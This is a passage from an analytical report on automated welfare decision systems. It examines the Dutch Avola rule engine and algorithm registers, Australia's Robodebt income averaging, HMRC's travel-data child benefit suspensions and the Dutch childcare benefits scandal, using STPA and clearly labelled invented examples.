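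The experiment does not show how often Avola is wrong. The participants were students or recent graduates who spent about three hours on the tasks, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to well-funded products with long development times. Six mixed teams are also too few to show that lawyers make no difference. But the handover that failed in the experiment closely resembles the one in French agencies.

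Checking the rules is hard because people with legal training can read the same provision differently. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) developed a method for validating coded law from an experiment in which legally trained participants coded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Bae (2026) reports in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that the same group had earlier found that such coders produced different results unless they first agreed on key terms. If the tester shares the coder's mistaken reading of the law, the mistaken rule will pass.

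Bae therefore tested coded law against records that other people had produced. He coded the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized enterprises, and compared the results with 10,901 statements in which listed companies had disclosed their status for a given year. The code agreed with 83–86% of the statements at first, and with 89–90% after he added one transitional provision, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. This provision is in the addenda to an amending decree, so a coder who reads only the main text will miss it. Companies can misstate their status, so agreement does not prove that a rule is coded correctly. But the comparison can expose a misreading that the coder's own tests would repeat. A municipality could run a similar test with applications in which a court or objections committee overruled the caseworker.

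Developers have begun using language models to write such rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes such a system and treats writing the rules as the bottleneck, because an engine that applies rules without error will apply a wrong rule as reliably as a right one.

An applicant can also lose out before the engine applies any rule. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, reported in the Law Gazette that the online system for Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, would not process a claim without a national insurance number. Under the regulations, a person can be entitled without one. The required field in the form would have delayed these claimants' first payment even if the eligibility table had been flawless. Mears (2024), in *You reap what you code*, argues that better design would have avoided such breaches of the rule of law. Outsiders have trouble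 finding them because the government has not published the system's source code (CPAG, *You reap what you code Rule of Law scorecard*, 2023).

### What the algorithm register leaves out

Dutch residents who want to know about a tool like Avola can consult the national Algorithm Register, in which agencies take part voluntarily. According to *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, the register contained 1,074 algorithms on 4 September 2025, 61% of them from municipalities. Two of the ten largest cities, Breda and Nijmegen, had registered none. Yet Breda had used dragnet methods to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods, which led to intrusive home visits, and knew that it had no legal basis for this.

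An entry may also contain little information. The Algorithm Register's *Social Domain* describes another tool for benefit decisions, used by about 80 municipalities, but its "impact assessment" field reads only "Field not filled in". Bagchi asked the ten cities for their impact assessments of fraud-detection and risk-profiling algorithms. Eight missed the legal deadline for a decision, and some assessments were very limited or did not exist.

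Like fraud investigators, the Dutch competition authority keeps some descriptions vague to protect its supervision, its officials told NL Digital Government, a government website. That reason hardly applies to eligibility rules, because the legislation behind them is already public and applicants are supposed to know what it requires.

In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) concludes that registers do not yet provide meaningful transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for agencies. Filling in the form can make an agency review its algorithms and their risks, even if no resident reads the entry.

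### Eight participants and a map

De Troya and colleagues, four researchers at Delft University of Technology, wanted to find out how much of the system around Avola people could reconstruct from a register entry. They worked with an unnamed municipality. Their eight participants were three municipal officials working on algorithm governance, the official responsible for Avola, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office, and one adviser each from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation.

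The researchers interviewed the four officials and drew a first map of the control structure, mainly from the register entry. The four outsiders discussed the register in a separate workshop. Two of the officials then attended a three-hour mapping workshop, and the four outsiders attended another. After a short introduction to STPA, each participant received the map on a large sheet of paper and 11 questions, such as what was missing and where they would place themselves. They worked alone for 40 minutes and compared notes for another 40. The researchers merged the six annotated maps into one.

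The officials mostly added the political bodies above the tool. The aldermen commissioned both Avola and the register, and they rely on the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a system. They answer to the city council, and national bodies are above both.

The civil society advisers added ways to complain that the register did not mention, including through the data protection authority and the civil courts. They doubted that many benefit applicants would file a freedom of information request, which the entry listed as a way to get more information. They also asked who had carried out the impact assessments, when, and whether these still applied to the version of Avola in use. The ombudsman's staff contributed the least to the map, adding youth support organisations and counsellors applicants can turn to. They mainly asked questions, such as whether applicants know which data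 the municipality uses.

The participants helped only with the map. The researchers did the rest of the STPA themselves, using what they had learned in the workshops. They named three losses: an applicant is denied eligibility, the system's performance deteriorates, or a person cannot contest a decision. The second does not fit the *STPA Handbook*'s definition of a loss well, because worse performance matters to an applicant only if it leads to a wrong decision. The study included no benefit recipients, caseworkers or developers. Recipients might have chosen different losses, such as debt or eviction, and the supplier may have had answers to some of the questions.

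### Four loss scenarios

The researchers then worked out four hypothetical scenarios, each involving more of the map than the one before. The study did not document any applicant who had lost a benefit in these ways, and the researchers found no evidence of fundamental rights violations in the assessment they read.

In the first scenario, a **caseworker accepts an error caused by outdated data**. Avola relies on records such as the population register, and a record may be out of date because the applicant did not report a change or a database had a fault. In Bagchi's example of how this could happen, a person once had too many assets to qualify and has since spent them, but the municipality has not updated its records. A rule engine would then apply the correct asset limit to an outdated amount.

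The caseworker is supposed to catch the error. But caseworkers may be short of time, and one of the civil society advisers pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions in which they decide. Those who depart from Avola's advice may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check, so agreeing is less work. De Troya and colleagues add that people may trust Avola because it seems only to apply the law. Such trust would be a form of automation bias, which a later section examines through experiments. A caseworker who understands the rules can see that the refusal depends on the assets and may ask the applicant about them, but the rules don't show that the figure is old.

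In the second scenario, the applicant complains, but nobody pools complaints from different applicants. The municipality passes each complaint to the caseworker handling the file. It also sends incident reports to the supplier, though the researchers, as outsiders, could not tell whether these reports covered individual decisions or only technical faults. According to the municipality's human rights impact assessment, nobody tracked error rates. The researchers infer that the municipality may deal with complaints one at a time and never ask the supplier to correct a recurring error.

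Suppose, for illustration, that 40 caseworkers each handle 100 applications a year and follow the system's advice, and that a faulty rule wrongly advises refusal in one application out of 200. The municipality then wrongly refuses 20 people a year. If a quarter of them complain, five caseworkers may each see one odd case. An official who saw all five complaints could notice that they involved the same rule. Someone who read that rule carefully might have prevented the problem, but if the cause were a faulty data feed, officials could find it only by pooling the complaints.

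In the third scenario, the applicant turns to an ombudsman who lacks the necessary documents. The ombudsman can investigate, and the municipality has to cooperate. But the impact assessment mentions only that "legal tests" take place before a new version goes into use and does not describe them. If nobody recorded which cases the testers tried and what results they expected, the duty to cooperate is of little help, and the ombudsman may be unable to tell the applicant whether the tool applied the law correctly.

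Finally, **outsiders have no evidence** with which to challenge the tool. A civil society organisation that wanted to take the municipality or the supplier to court could learn from the register only that the two impact assessments existed. The researchers obtained the human rights assessment with the municipality's help. Its answer to the question on error rates was that errors happen, but "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An official told them that the municipality lacked the expertise or resources for a fuller assessment. The supplier may have tested Avola thoroughly, but if so, the results did not reach the form. An official who has not counted the households affected may well consider an error rate of half a percent marginal, although it amounts to 20 households in the invented example.

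De Troya and colleagues conclude that they could not have found these hazards from the register alone. Their conclusion is convincing, but it does not show how much the workshops contributed. Three of the scenarios depend on the missing error rates and the unexplained legal tests, which came from the impact assessment. An analyst might have found much the same hazards by reading that document, without any workshop participants.

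### Why rules can count as opaque

A rule such as "assets at most €7,500" is about as readable as a model can be. De Troya and colleagues still treat opacity as a hazard, because how opaque a decision is depends on who is trying to understand it. A caseworker, an applicant and an ombudsman each need to know why the tool gave its advice, but they have access to different information. The municipality had not published the coded rules. Its register entry named the relevant articles of law, but the civil society advisers could not tell from it what type of algorithm Avola was or which features it used.

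In the handbook's terms, opaque logic is a cause rather than a hazard, since a municipality can pay everyone correctly using rules that nobody outside has seen. But the researchers identified a real problem, because people outside the municipality could not read the rules and even people inside it did not know how often the advice was wrong. Replacing the engine with a simpler one would not change either of these facts.

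Publication would help more here than it would have in Rotterdam. An ombudsman or a welfare lawyer could compare each rule with the statute and might find a condition that the coders had misread. The applicant has a better chance of spotting a mistake in her data, if the municipality shows her which data it used. The municipality would have to start counting wrong refusals, because neither the rules nor her file would show how many there are.

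### The ombudsman staff's objection

The two ombudsman researchers doubted that they needed a map of the system. They were more interested in what a decision does to a person than in how the system produces it. One observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The other said that their office looks at the human interest, which requires "a completely different way of thinking". This researcher also said that the register gives an "illusion of explanatory power".

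De Troya and colleagues accept that maps leave out the human story and are unlikely to address the concerns of the people affected. An arrow labelled "complaint" does not show that an applicant is too frightened to write, so analysts who have never met her may assume that the channel works. Still, an ombudsman who knows only individual stories cannot easily tell whether ten people have run into the same faulty rule or ten different problems.

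The workshops suggested how the two approaches might be combined. One of the ombudsman's researchers wrote on the map that a check might fail because the data were out of date, and the Delft researchers based their first scenario on that note.

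## Robodebt and Britain's child benefit checks: matched data treated as proof

Data matching lets an agency look for wrong payments without a risk profile or a rule engine. The agency compares its files with another body's and picks out people whose details differ. A difference may mean that somebody gave false information, but it may also mean that the two bodies recorded different things, or that one of the records is wrong or missing.

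From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government compared welfare recipients' files with tax records and demanded repayment from people whose figures didn't match. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, compared its child benefit files with travel records and stopped paying families who seemed to have left the country. Both comparisons were easy to understand. Both governments acted on mismatches before finding out what had caused them, and left citizens to prove they had done nothing wrong.

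### Yearly earnings and fortnightly benefits

The Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave earnings for the whole year. The Income Compliance Program, which became known as Robodebt, therefore assumed that people had earned the same amount in all 26 fortnights. For many recipients, the agency then calculated a debt from the difference between this average and the income they had reported while on benefits, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains.

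An example with invented rates shows what could go wrong. The full benefit is A$550 a fortnight. A recipient may earn A$150 without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for every further dollar. For earnings between A$150 and A$1,250,

benefit = 550 − 0.5 × (earnings − 150).

The benefit is zero for anyone earning more than A$1,250 a fortnight. A woman works for the first half of the tax year, earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. When her job ends, she applies for the benefit, truthfully reports no earnings, and receives A$550 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. The tax office has a record of A$26,000 in earnings for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

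| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | A$550 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due according to the average | – | A$125 |
| Supposed overpayment | – | A$425 |

The calculated debt is 13 × A$425, or A$5,525, although she owes nothing. Averaging has moved half of her wages from months when she received no benefit to months when she did.

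Averaging does no harm to somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, and it can hide a real debt when earnings vary. Suppose another recipient is on benefits all year, earns A$300 every second fortnight and reports none of it. Each of those 13 payments is A$75 too high, so she owes A$975. But her average is A$150 a fortnight, exactly the amount she is allowed to earn, so the calculation shows no debt.

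Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, wrote in *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that people without standard full-time jobs were unlikely to have stable earnings. Students were especially exposed to errors from averaging because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. He also found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

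In its 2022 report *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee estimated that the programme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

### Legal advice and expected savings

A Royal Commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. A lawyer who compared the calculation with the Act could therefore have found the fault before the first letter went out.

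The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) indicate how such a warning could fail to reach the people in charge. The Commission wanted every new policy proposal to state whether it needed a change in the law, and to include any legal advice on that question when it went to ministers. It also wanted departments to stop leaving legal advice in draft, which can let officials treat the question as still open when the advice is unwelcome. Within three months of receiving a draft, the social services department should either have it completed or record why not.

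The Commission also recommended that the welfare agencies document the assumptions and data behind the savings they expected from compliance measures, so that the finance department could test them. This matters for safety as well as accounting, because officials have a reason not to ask whether debts exist once a budget includes the money expected from recovering them.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated each mismatch, and the scheme automated much of that work. Employees who dealt with recipients could still see what was happening, but the Commission evidently thought too few managers listened to them. It recommended consulting frontline staff when designing new programmes and giving them a better way to report problems.

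### Debts that recipients had to disprove

An organisation that claims a debt normally has to show that the debt exists. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof. The agency's average stood unless the recipient produced better evidence, such as payslips. The woman in the example would have had to document a job she had left long before. A 2016 law had removed the six-year limit on recovering such debts, so she might have had to do this many years later. The Commission recommended restoring the limit.

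Some people could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The agency was supposed to mark vulnerable recipients in its files and exclude them or give them more help, but it applied the markers inconsistently and they often lapsed. Some private debt collectors had incentives to mention the enforcement measures people might face if they did not pay.

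In STPA terms, the agency takes an unsafe control action when it raises a debt against a recipient who reported her income correctly. Collecting the money while she disputes the debt is also unsafe, because of its timing. The Commission recommended that the agency stop recovery during a review or dispute unless the law expressly allows it.

When recipients appealed, the lower tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued. The Commission recommended publishing important first-instance rulings on social security and setting up a system to bring significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials. Without these measures, a ruling could cancel one person's debt and leave the method in use for everyone else. The Dutch municipality that used Avola risked the same problem on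 a smaller scale if it handled each complaint separately.

A clear letter would have helped people object. A sentence such as "We divided your yearly wages by 26 and assumed that you earned this amount while you were on benefits" would have shown the woman at once what was wrong. She would still have needed the payslips, and people unable to answer would still have received a debt. Publishing the rule might have achieved more. When Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter. The Commission later recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

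Robodebt comes closer than any of the Dutch systems to being a hazard that understanding the model would have removed, because the fault was in the arithmetic. A careful reading would have ended the similar mistake in the invented municipality's wage rule. In Australia, tribunal members read the rule correctly and said so, yet averaging continued until 2019. Understanding the rule made the hazard easier to notice, but removing it required officials and ministers willing to give up the savings.

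The government had a legitimate aim. Some recipients had been overpaid, and a gap between tax and benefit records is a sensible reason to ask about their earnings. The Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to a summary released by DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry, but honest mistakes also lead to overpayments. To recover them, an agency has to know what people earned in each fortnight, which average earnings could not show. The Commission concluded that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", in a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

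In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised that June. The Commission's report included a sealed chapter recommending that authorities consider civil and criminal proceedings against individuals (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The government agreed to a further settlement with victims in 2025.

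### Flights out without a flight home

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families in the United Kingdom, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Parents must normally live in the country to qualify. After approving a claim for a newborn, HMRC may have no contact with the family until the child is 16, so a parent who emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving the money for years. The most detailed account of how HMRC tried to find such parents is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

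HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with passenger information from airlines. The Home Office returned the names of people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where anyone lived.

Airlines supply this information before departure, so it includes passengers who never boarded. British border officers do not record departures, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems did not contain the officers' records of arrivals. The comparison covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry or train seemed to have stayed abroad. So did residents of Northern Ireland who flew out of Belfast, returned through Dublin and drove across the open land border.

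Some return journeys were missing for no obvious reason. Simon Pilbrow took his wife and two children to Vienna for five days in 2023, on return flights from Heathrow. In October 2025 HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit, according to *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, published by The Detail, a news site that investigated the scheme with the Guardian. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes the case of Sharna Vincent, whose family had booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but cancelled it because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter arrived two years later. Another mother did not board her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate.

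### From the pilot to the rollout

HMRC first tested the method on a random sample of 200,000 claimants between March and December 2024. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Experienced staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which British employers deduct income tax, for evidence of continuing employment. This check removed about one match in eight. HMRC opened an enquiry into 3,656 of the remaining claims and suspended payment on each as soon as its enquiry began.

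HMRC eventually found 61% of these claimants ineligible. Those found ineligible made up only about 1% of the original sample, so the matching was impressive as a search tool, but a match was still poor proof that a particular family was ineligible. Even after experienced staff had checked the matches, HMRC suspended the benefits of 1,411 people who were entitled to them.

Before expanding the process in August 2025, HMRC moved the PAYE check from the beginning of the enquiry to the end. A minister told Parliament that this was meant to streamline the process (UK Parliament, 2025). HMRC gave the National Audit Office a more specific reason, which was that the experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available and the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. HMRC also replaced the short letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area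 with one of 14 pages and more than 70 questions. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed on both changes at a workshop in May.

The third change, which nobody had planned, was that the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A 12-month search in 2025 would not have found Pilbrow's and Vincent's trips in 2023.

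No single official was responsible for the whole process. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but HMRC did not tell the board about the changes, and decisions about how to use the data were outside the board's remit. HMRC's internal auditors later found that staff had made key decisions without enough scrutiny and without formally assessing the risks.

HMRC also expanded the checks faster than it could learn from their results. It opened 268 enquiries in the week of 8 September and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. Families had a month to reply, so the first large batches of letters had produced few results when the next batches went out. HMRC opened about two-fifths of all the enquiries in the two weeks beginning 13 October, when it was becoming aware that something was wrong. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month.

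### How many families HMRC wrongly suspended

HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By 27 July, it had confirmed about 14,400 as eligible and found about 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open, according to a letter of 2 September from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, to the House of Commons Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). The suspension was therefore wrongful in about 61% of the completed cases.

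Earlier figures were very different. In an internal report in November 2025, HMRC still predicted that 64% of cases would be ineligible, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. In January, Marks told MPs that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 claimants, or 71%, as eligible, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He corrected this to 13,700 in March, after Parliament had supervised the scheme with wrong numbers for several months. HMRC had mistakenly counted cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

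The final figures are also uncertain, because HMRC did not establish where every family lived. After the problems emerged, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some who had emigrated may have kept the benefit. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may still have been eligible. Marks told the committee in January that claimants in 5,600 open cases had not responded at all, and that HMRC therefore deemed them to have left the country. The number of claimants counted as ineligible rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February.

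A parent who does not reply to the letter may have emigrated, but may also have moved house within Britain or be too ill to deal with it. Silence is still some evidence of emigration, because a parent in Britain who loses £45 a week has a strong reason to telephone, and a parent abroad may never see the letter. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that claimants overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal.

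### What the missing check would have prevented

Public criticism and HMRC's apologies focused on the PAYE check. The National Audit Office's figures from April 2026 make it possible to estimate how much difference the check would have made.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
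| Otherwise found eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 |

If HMRC had checked PAYE records first, it could have spared 5,327 families. It would still have suspended the benefits of 8,829 others who were entitled to them, more than 60% of all the families whose benefits it wrongly suspended. PAYE records contain no evidence of work for people who are self-employed or out of work, and The Detail reported that these groups were the majority of cases.

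The suspension itself therefore did most of the harm. In the terms of the *STPA Handbook*, HMRC suspended payment too early, before eligible claimants could answer. Immediate suspension had been part of its procedure since the pilot, where it affected too few people to attract attention, and HMRC took the high proportion of ineligible claims as confirmation that it was justified.

HMRC stressed that no computer made these decisions. Employees opened every enquiry, suspended every payment and assessed the evidence. But when they decided to suspend a payment, they usually knew little more about the family than the travel record showed. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the travel data should only start an enquiry, not determine eligibility. Yet by suspending payments because of that data, HMRC treated families as ineligible, at least temporarily.

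### A clear reason and an impossible request

The letters gave families a fairly clear explanation, citing a particular trip and stating that there was no record of a return. Pilbrow could see immediately what was wrong, and he would have learned nothing useful from a more sophisticated explanation of the matching. The explanation helped him object, but it reached him after HMRC had stopped the money.

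Families then had to prove that they lived in the UK. HMRC asked for bank statements, a school letter, a summary of medical records, and tickets showing when they had left and re-entered the country. A family that had never travelled could not produce such tickets. An advice organisation later suggested that HMRC ask people whether they had made the journey.

Claimants know where they live and HMRC cannot observe it, which is an argument for placing the burden of proof on them. The argument is weaker when the agency already holds relevant evidence, as HMRC did in its PAYE records. It also depends on proof being easy to supply. In its assessment before the rollout, HMRC predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants, but its staff had not asked its own customer service specialists to help design the letters.

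A family with two children whose payments were wrongly suspended for eight weeks would have gone without about £360. HMRC later paid the arrears, but it could not tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average. By April 2026 it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. HMRC cited the low number of complaints and payments as a sign that the effects were limited. These numbers are a poor measure of harm, because compensation depended largely on people complaining and showing a loss.

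A full understanding of the matching rule would probably have removed the hazard for Northern Ireland. Anyone who understood the rule and knew how people there travel could have predicted the error, and HMRC had the power to exclude the affected routes. Of 826 Northern Irish claimants under investigation, 744 (90%) were eligible. Athow thought the pilot had included too few Northern Irish claimants, perhaps 140, to reveal the problem. Cancelled trips and lost records were harder to deal with, because HMRC knew that the data contained such errors but not which families they affected. Suspending payments early would therefore have remained a hazard however well everyone understood the rule.

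### The case for checking, and a month's notice

HMRC's defence is stronger than the Australian government's, because HMRC did find people who were no longer entitled to the benefit by using the travel data. It estimated that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on Child Benefit, and that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had considered asking all claimants to confirm their eligibility periodically, but thought it better to trouble fewer than 1% of them. The National Audit Office criticised the rollout but urged HMRC to continue with such new methods. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, told Marks that its members had no problem with HMRC pursuing fraud and error.

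HMRC did not need to stop payments first to do any of this. Four weeks of Child Benefit cost £108 for one child and £180 for two. If HMRC had given all 9,300 ineligible claimants four weeks' notice, it would have paid out between £1 million and £1.7 million more, or at most 3% of the savings it reported, and could have tried to recover the money. The internal report from November 2025 also defended immediate suspension on the grounds that it prompted people to get in touch. It probably did, but this means HMRC was withholding income from families to get them to answer a letter.

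HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. It now looks at PAYE records first, includes ferry and rail journeys, and excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland and cases in which the child was born after the supposed absence. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payment, and another month before it decides whether to end their entitlement. In a shorter initial letter, HMRC asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four and allows for people who did not travel as planned. Advice organisations still consider a month short, because HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive.

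By the end of July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. That share will probably rise, since eligible people tend to reply sooner and their cases close first. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government originally announced. HMRC is considering a longer search period to limit the shortfall, with safeguards against investigating the same family twice over the same absence. HMRC will still write to many families who have never left the country, but those who answer within the month will keep their benefit while it checks.

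## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: fraud signals passed between offices

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the officials who checked a parent's claim often did not know why it had been sent to them, whereas HMRC's letters named the trip that had raised suspicion. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays benefits, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. It could accuse parents just for sending in supporting documents late (DutchNews, 2023). It stopped their childcare allowance and demanded back everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Families lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

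More than 69,000 people later applied for compensation, according to a government letter published by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). By the end of 2025 the government had paid recognised victims over €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 each, according to answers to the Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures imply roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

### Law, model and database

The law, the risk model and the fraud database played different roles in the scandal. The repayments began in 2004, but the benefits office acquired the model and the database only in 2013. Many accounts still treat an algorithm as central. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), for example, attributes the false accusations to an anti-fraud policy based on a risk-detection algorithm.

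The law determined how large the debts became. In an invented example, a year of childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers €9,000, and the mother pays only €900 of the remaining €1,000. Under the tax authority's strict reading of the law, she could lose the whole €9,000 over the missing €100. The Council of State, one of the country's highest administrative courts, allowed the authority to demand full repayment for years before changing its interpretation, according to Enbergs's Delft master's thesis, *Controlling the Point of Emergence* (2024). The law also had no hardship clause for individual cases, so officials could not treat honest mistakes differently from fraud. The Brussels Times' *Political overshooting in the Dutch polder* mentions single mothers on welfare with debts of more than €50,000.

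The risk classification model determined whose claims officials checked. The Dutch finance ministry described it in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model gave new and changed claims for rent and childcare allowance a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for, without seeing the score or the reason for it. New applicants could wait several months for their first payment, while people already receiving an allowance kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase. If documents did not arrive, or the office failed to record them properly, officials wrongly reduced the allowance.

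The model was meant to prevent misuse and to protect applicants from mistakes, according to Eerste Kamer (2024). The ministry had hoped that early checks would spare parents large repayments, but it later acknowledged that the checks often led to them because the law was so strict.

The database, *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV), stored suspicions that staff entered from citizens' tips, other agencies' reports and their own checks. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) examined what happened to the 9,084 people whom the benefits office registered from 2014 to 2019. Many of its figures are estimates from a sample of 450 files. About one registration in five did not record a suspicion. Some of the people in these registrations had reported identity theft, and others had called to ask how long a decision would take because they were running out of money.

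As far as PwC could establish, the benefits risk model did not use data from the database, and the model's results did not lead to people being added to the database. Even if all 9,084 had been wronged parents, they would make up little more than a fifth of the recognised victims. The database therefore cannot explain most of the harm, but its failures are unusually well documented.

### One database, different standards

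In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025) applied STPA to the processes around the database. They describe three mechanisms that safety engineers already knew from other fields. The first is a lack of control coordination, which can arise when several controllers perform the same function without agreeing on how to do it.

Several divisions of the tax authority entered signals in the database. The benefits office registered a signal only if its fraud desk thought it worth investigating. According to PwC, the divisions for private taxpayers and small businesses registered signals immediately and assessed them afterwards. If a signal did not merit investigation, they marked it "closed", but colleagues could still read it. An entry could therefore mean that an official had found grounds for an investigation, or that nobody had assessed the signal yet. The database kept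 no log of who had viewed or changed an entry.

In a hypothetical case, the division for private taxpayers registers a signal about an odd deduction in a mother's tax return, then finds that the deduction is correct and closes the signal. The next year, her former partner tells the benefits office that the children live with him. An official there looks her up, finds the old entry and mistakes it for a colleague's considered suspicion. He registers her again, ticks a box labelled "1x1" and puts her on a monitoring list. His colleagues establish that the children do live with her, but they also find that she has paid €100 too little towards their childcare, and they reclaim €9,000 from her.

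The file is invented, but PwC found that an earlier entry could lead to a new one, and that the benefits office often put people on the monitoring list the same day it registered them. In about 250 cases it also stopped the benefit that day without an investigation. The office handled essentially identical files in dozens of ways. To reconstruct one person's history, PwC had to combine information from about ten systems, which caseworkers could not easily do. Officials concluded in 5,800 cases that somebody had received money unlawfully, but in about 4,000 of them the file contained no report explaining why. "Unlawfully" also covered people who had reported a pay rise late, so it did not imply intent.

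The office also rarely removed old suspicions, deleting the entries of only 21 of the 9,084 people. In the early years about 4,500 employees could read the database. PwC found more than 25 copies of its contents on a shared drive that the benefits office had said was clean.

### The monitoring list and runaway feedback

Officials manually checked any new claim or change from people on the monitoring list. The system normally processed such changes automatically, with almost no delay. The benefits office put 4,343 of the registered people on the list, and they stayed there for an average of 4.8 years. For 773 of them, at least one check took more than six months. About 400 people remained on the list after officials had found that they were receiving the right benefits, much as people in Rotterdam were investigated again after a favourable result.

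Enbergs and colleagues regard the list as part of a runaway feedback loop, in which a process amplifies its own effects. They write that people on the list faced more checks, which made a finding of fraud more likely, and that until 2019 the tax authority used data from the list to train and test the models that flagged people.

An invented example shows how such a loop can grow without any difference in behaviour. An office pays benefits to 1,000 parents who use a childminder and 1,000 who use a daycare centre. It checks parents on its monitoring list five times a year and everybody else once. Each check has a 10% chance of ending in a recorded error, for instance because a document goes missing. The chance that a parent on the list has at least one recorded error in a year is

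1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41,

compared with 0.10 for other parents. Because of a few tips, the list starts with 200 childminder users and 100 daycare users. At the end of each year, the office trains a model on which parents had a recorded error, and adds the 200 parents with the highest scores to the list.

| Year | Childminder users on the list | Daycare users on the list | Childminder users with a recorded error | Daycare users with a recorded error |
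|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 162 | 131 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 224 | 131 |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 286 | 131 |

After the first year, the model associates childminders with errors, so all 200 new places on the list go to childminder users. Those parents then face five checks a year, which produces more recorded errors and appears to confirm the model. By the third year, childminder users seem more than twice as likely to make errors, although nothing about the parents has changed.

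The loop depends on how the office counts. If it trained the model on the result of each check instead, the error rate would be 10% in both groups, so the model would not rank either group as riskier. Training on a random sample of parents, each checked once, would also stop the loop.

The evidence for a loop of this kind in the benefits office is mixed. The Ministerie van Financiën confirms that claims selected by the model were used to train later versions, which is a feedback path, but not one that runs through the monitoring list. PwC found that the database did not feed the model. The list was a separate instrument and could still have fed it, but the short STPA paper does not document that path in detail. The ministry also used randomly selected claims for training, which would have weakened any loop.

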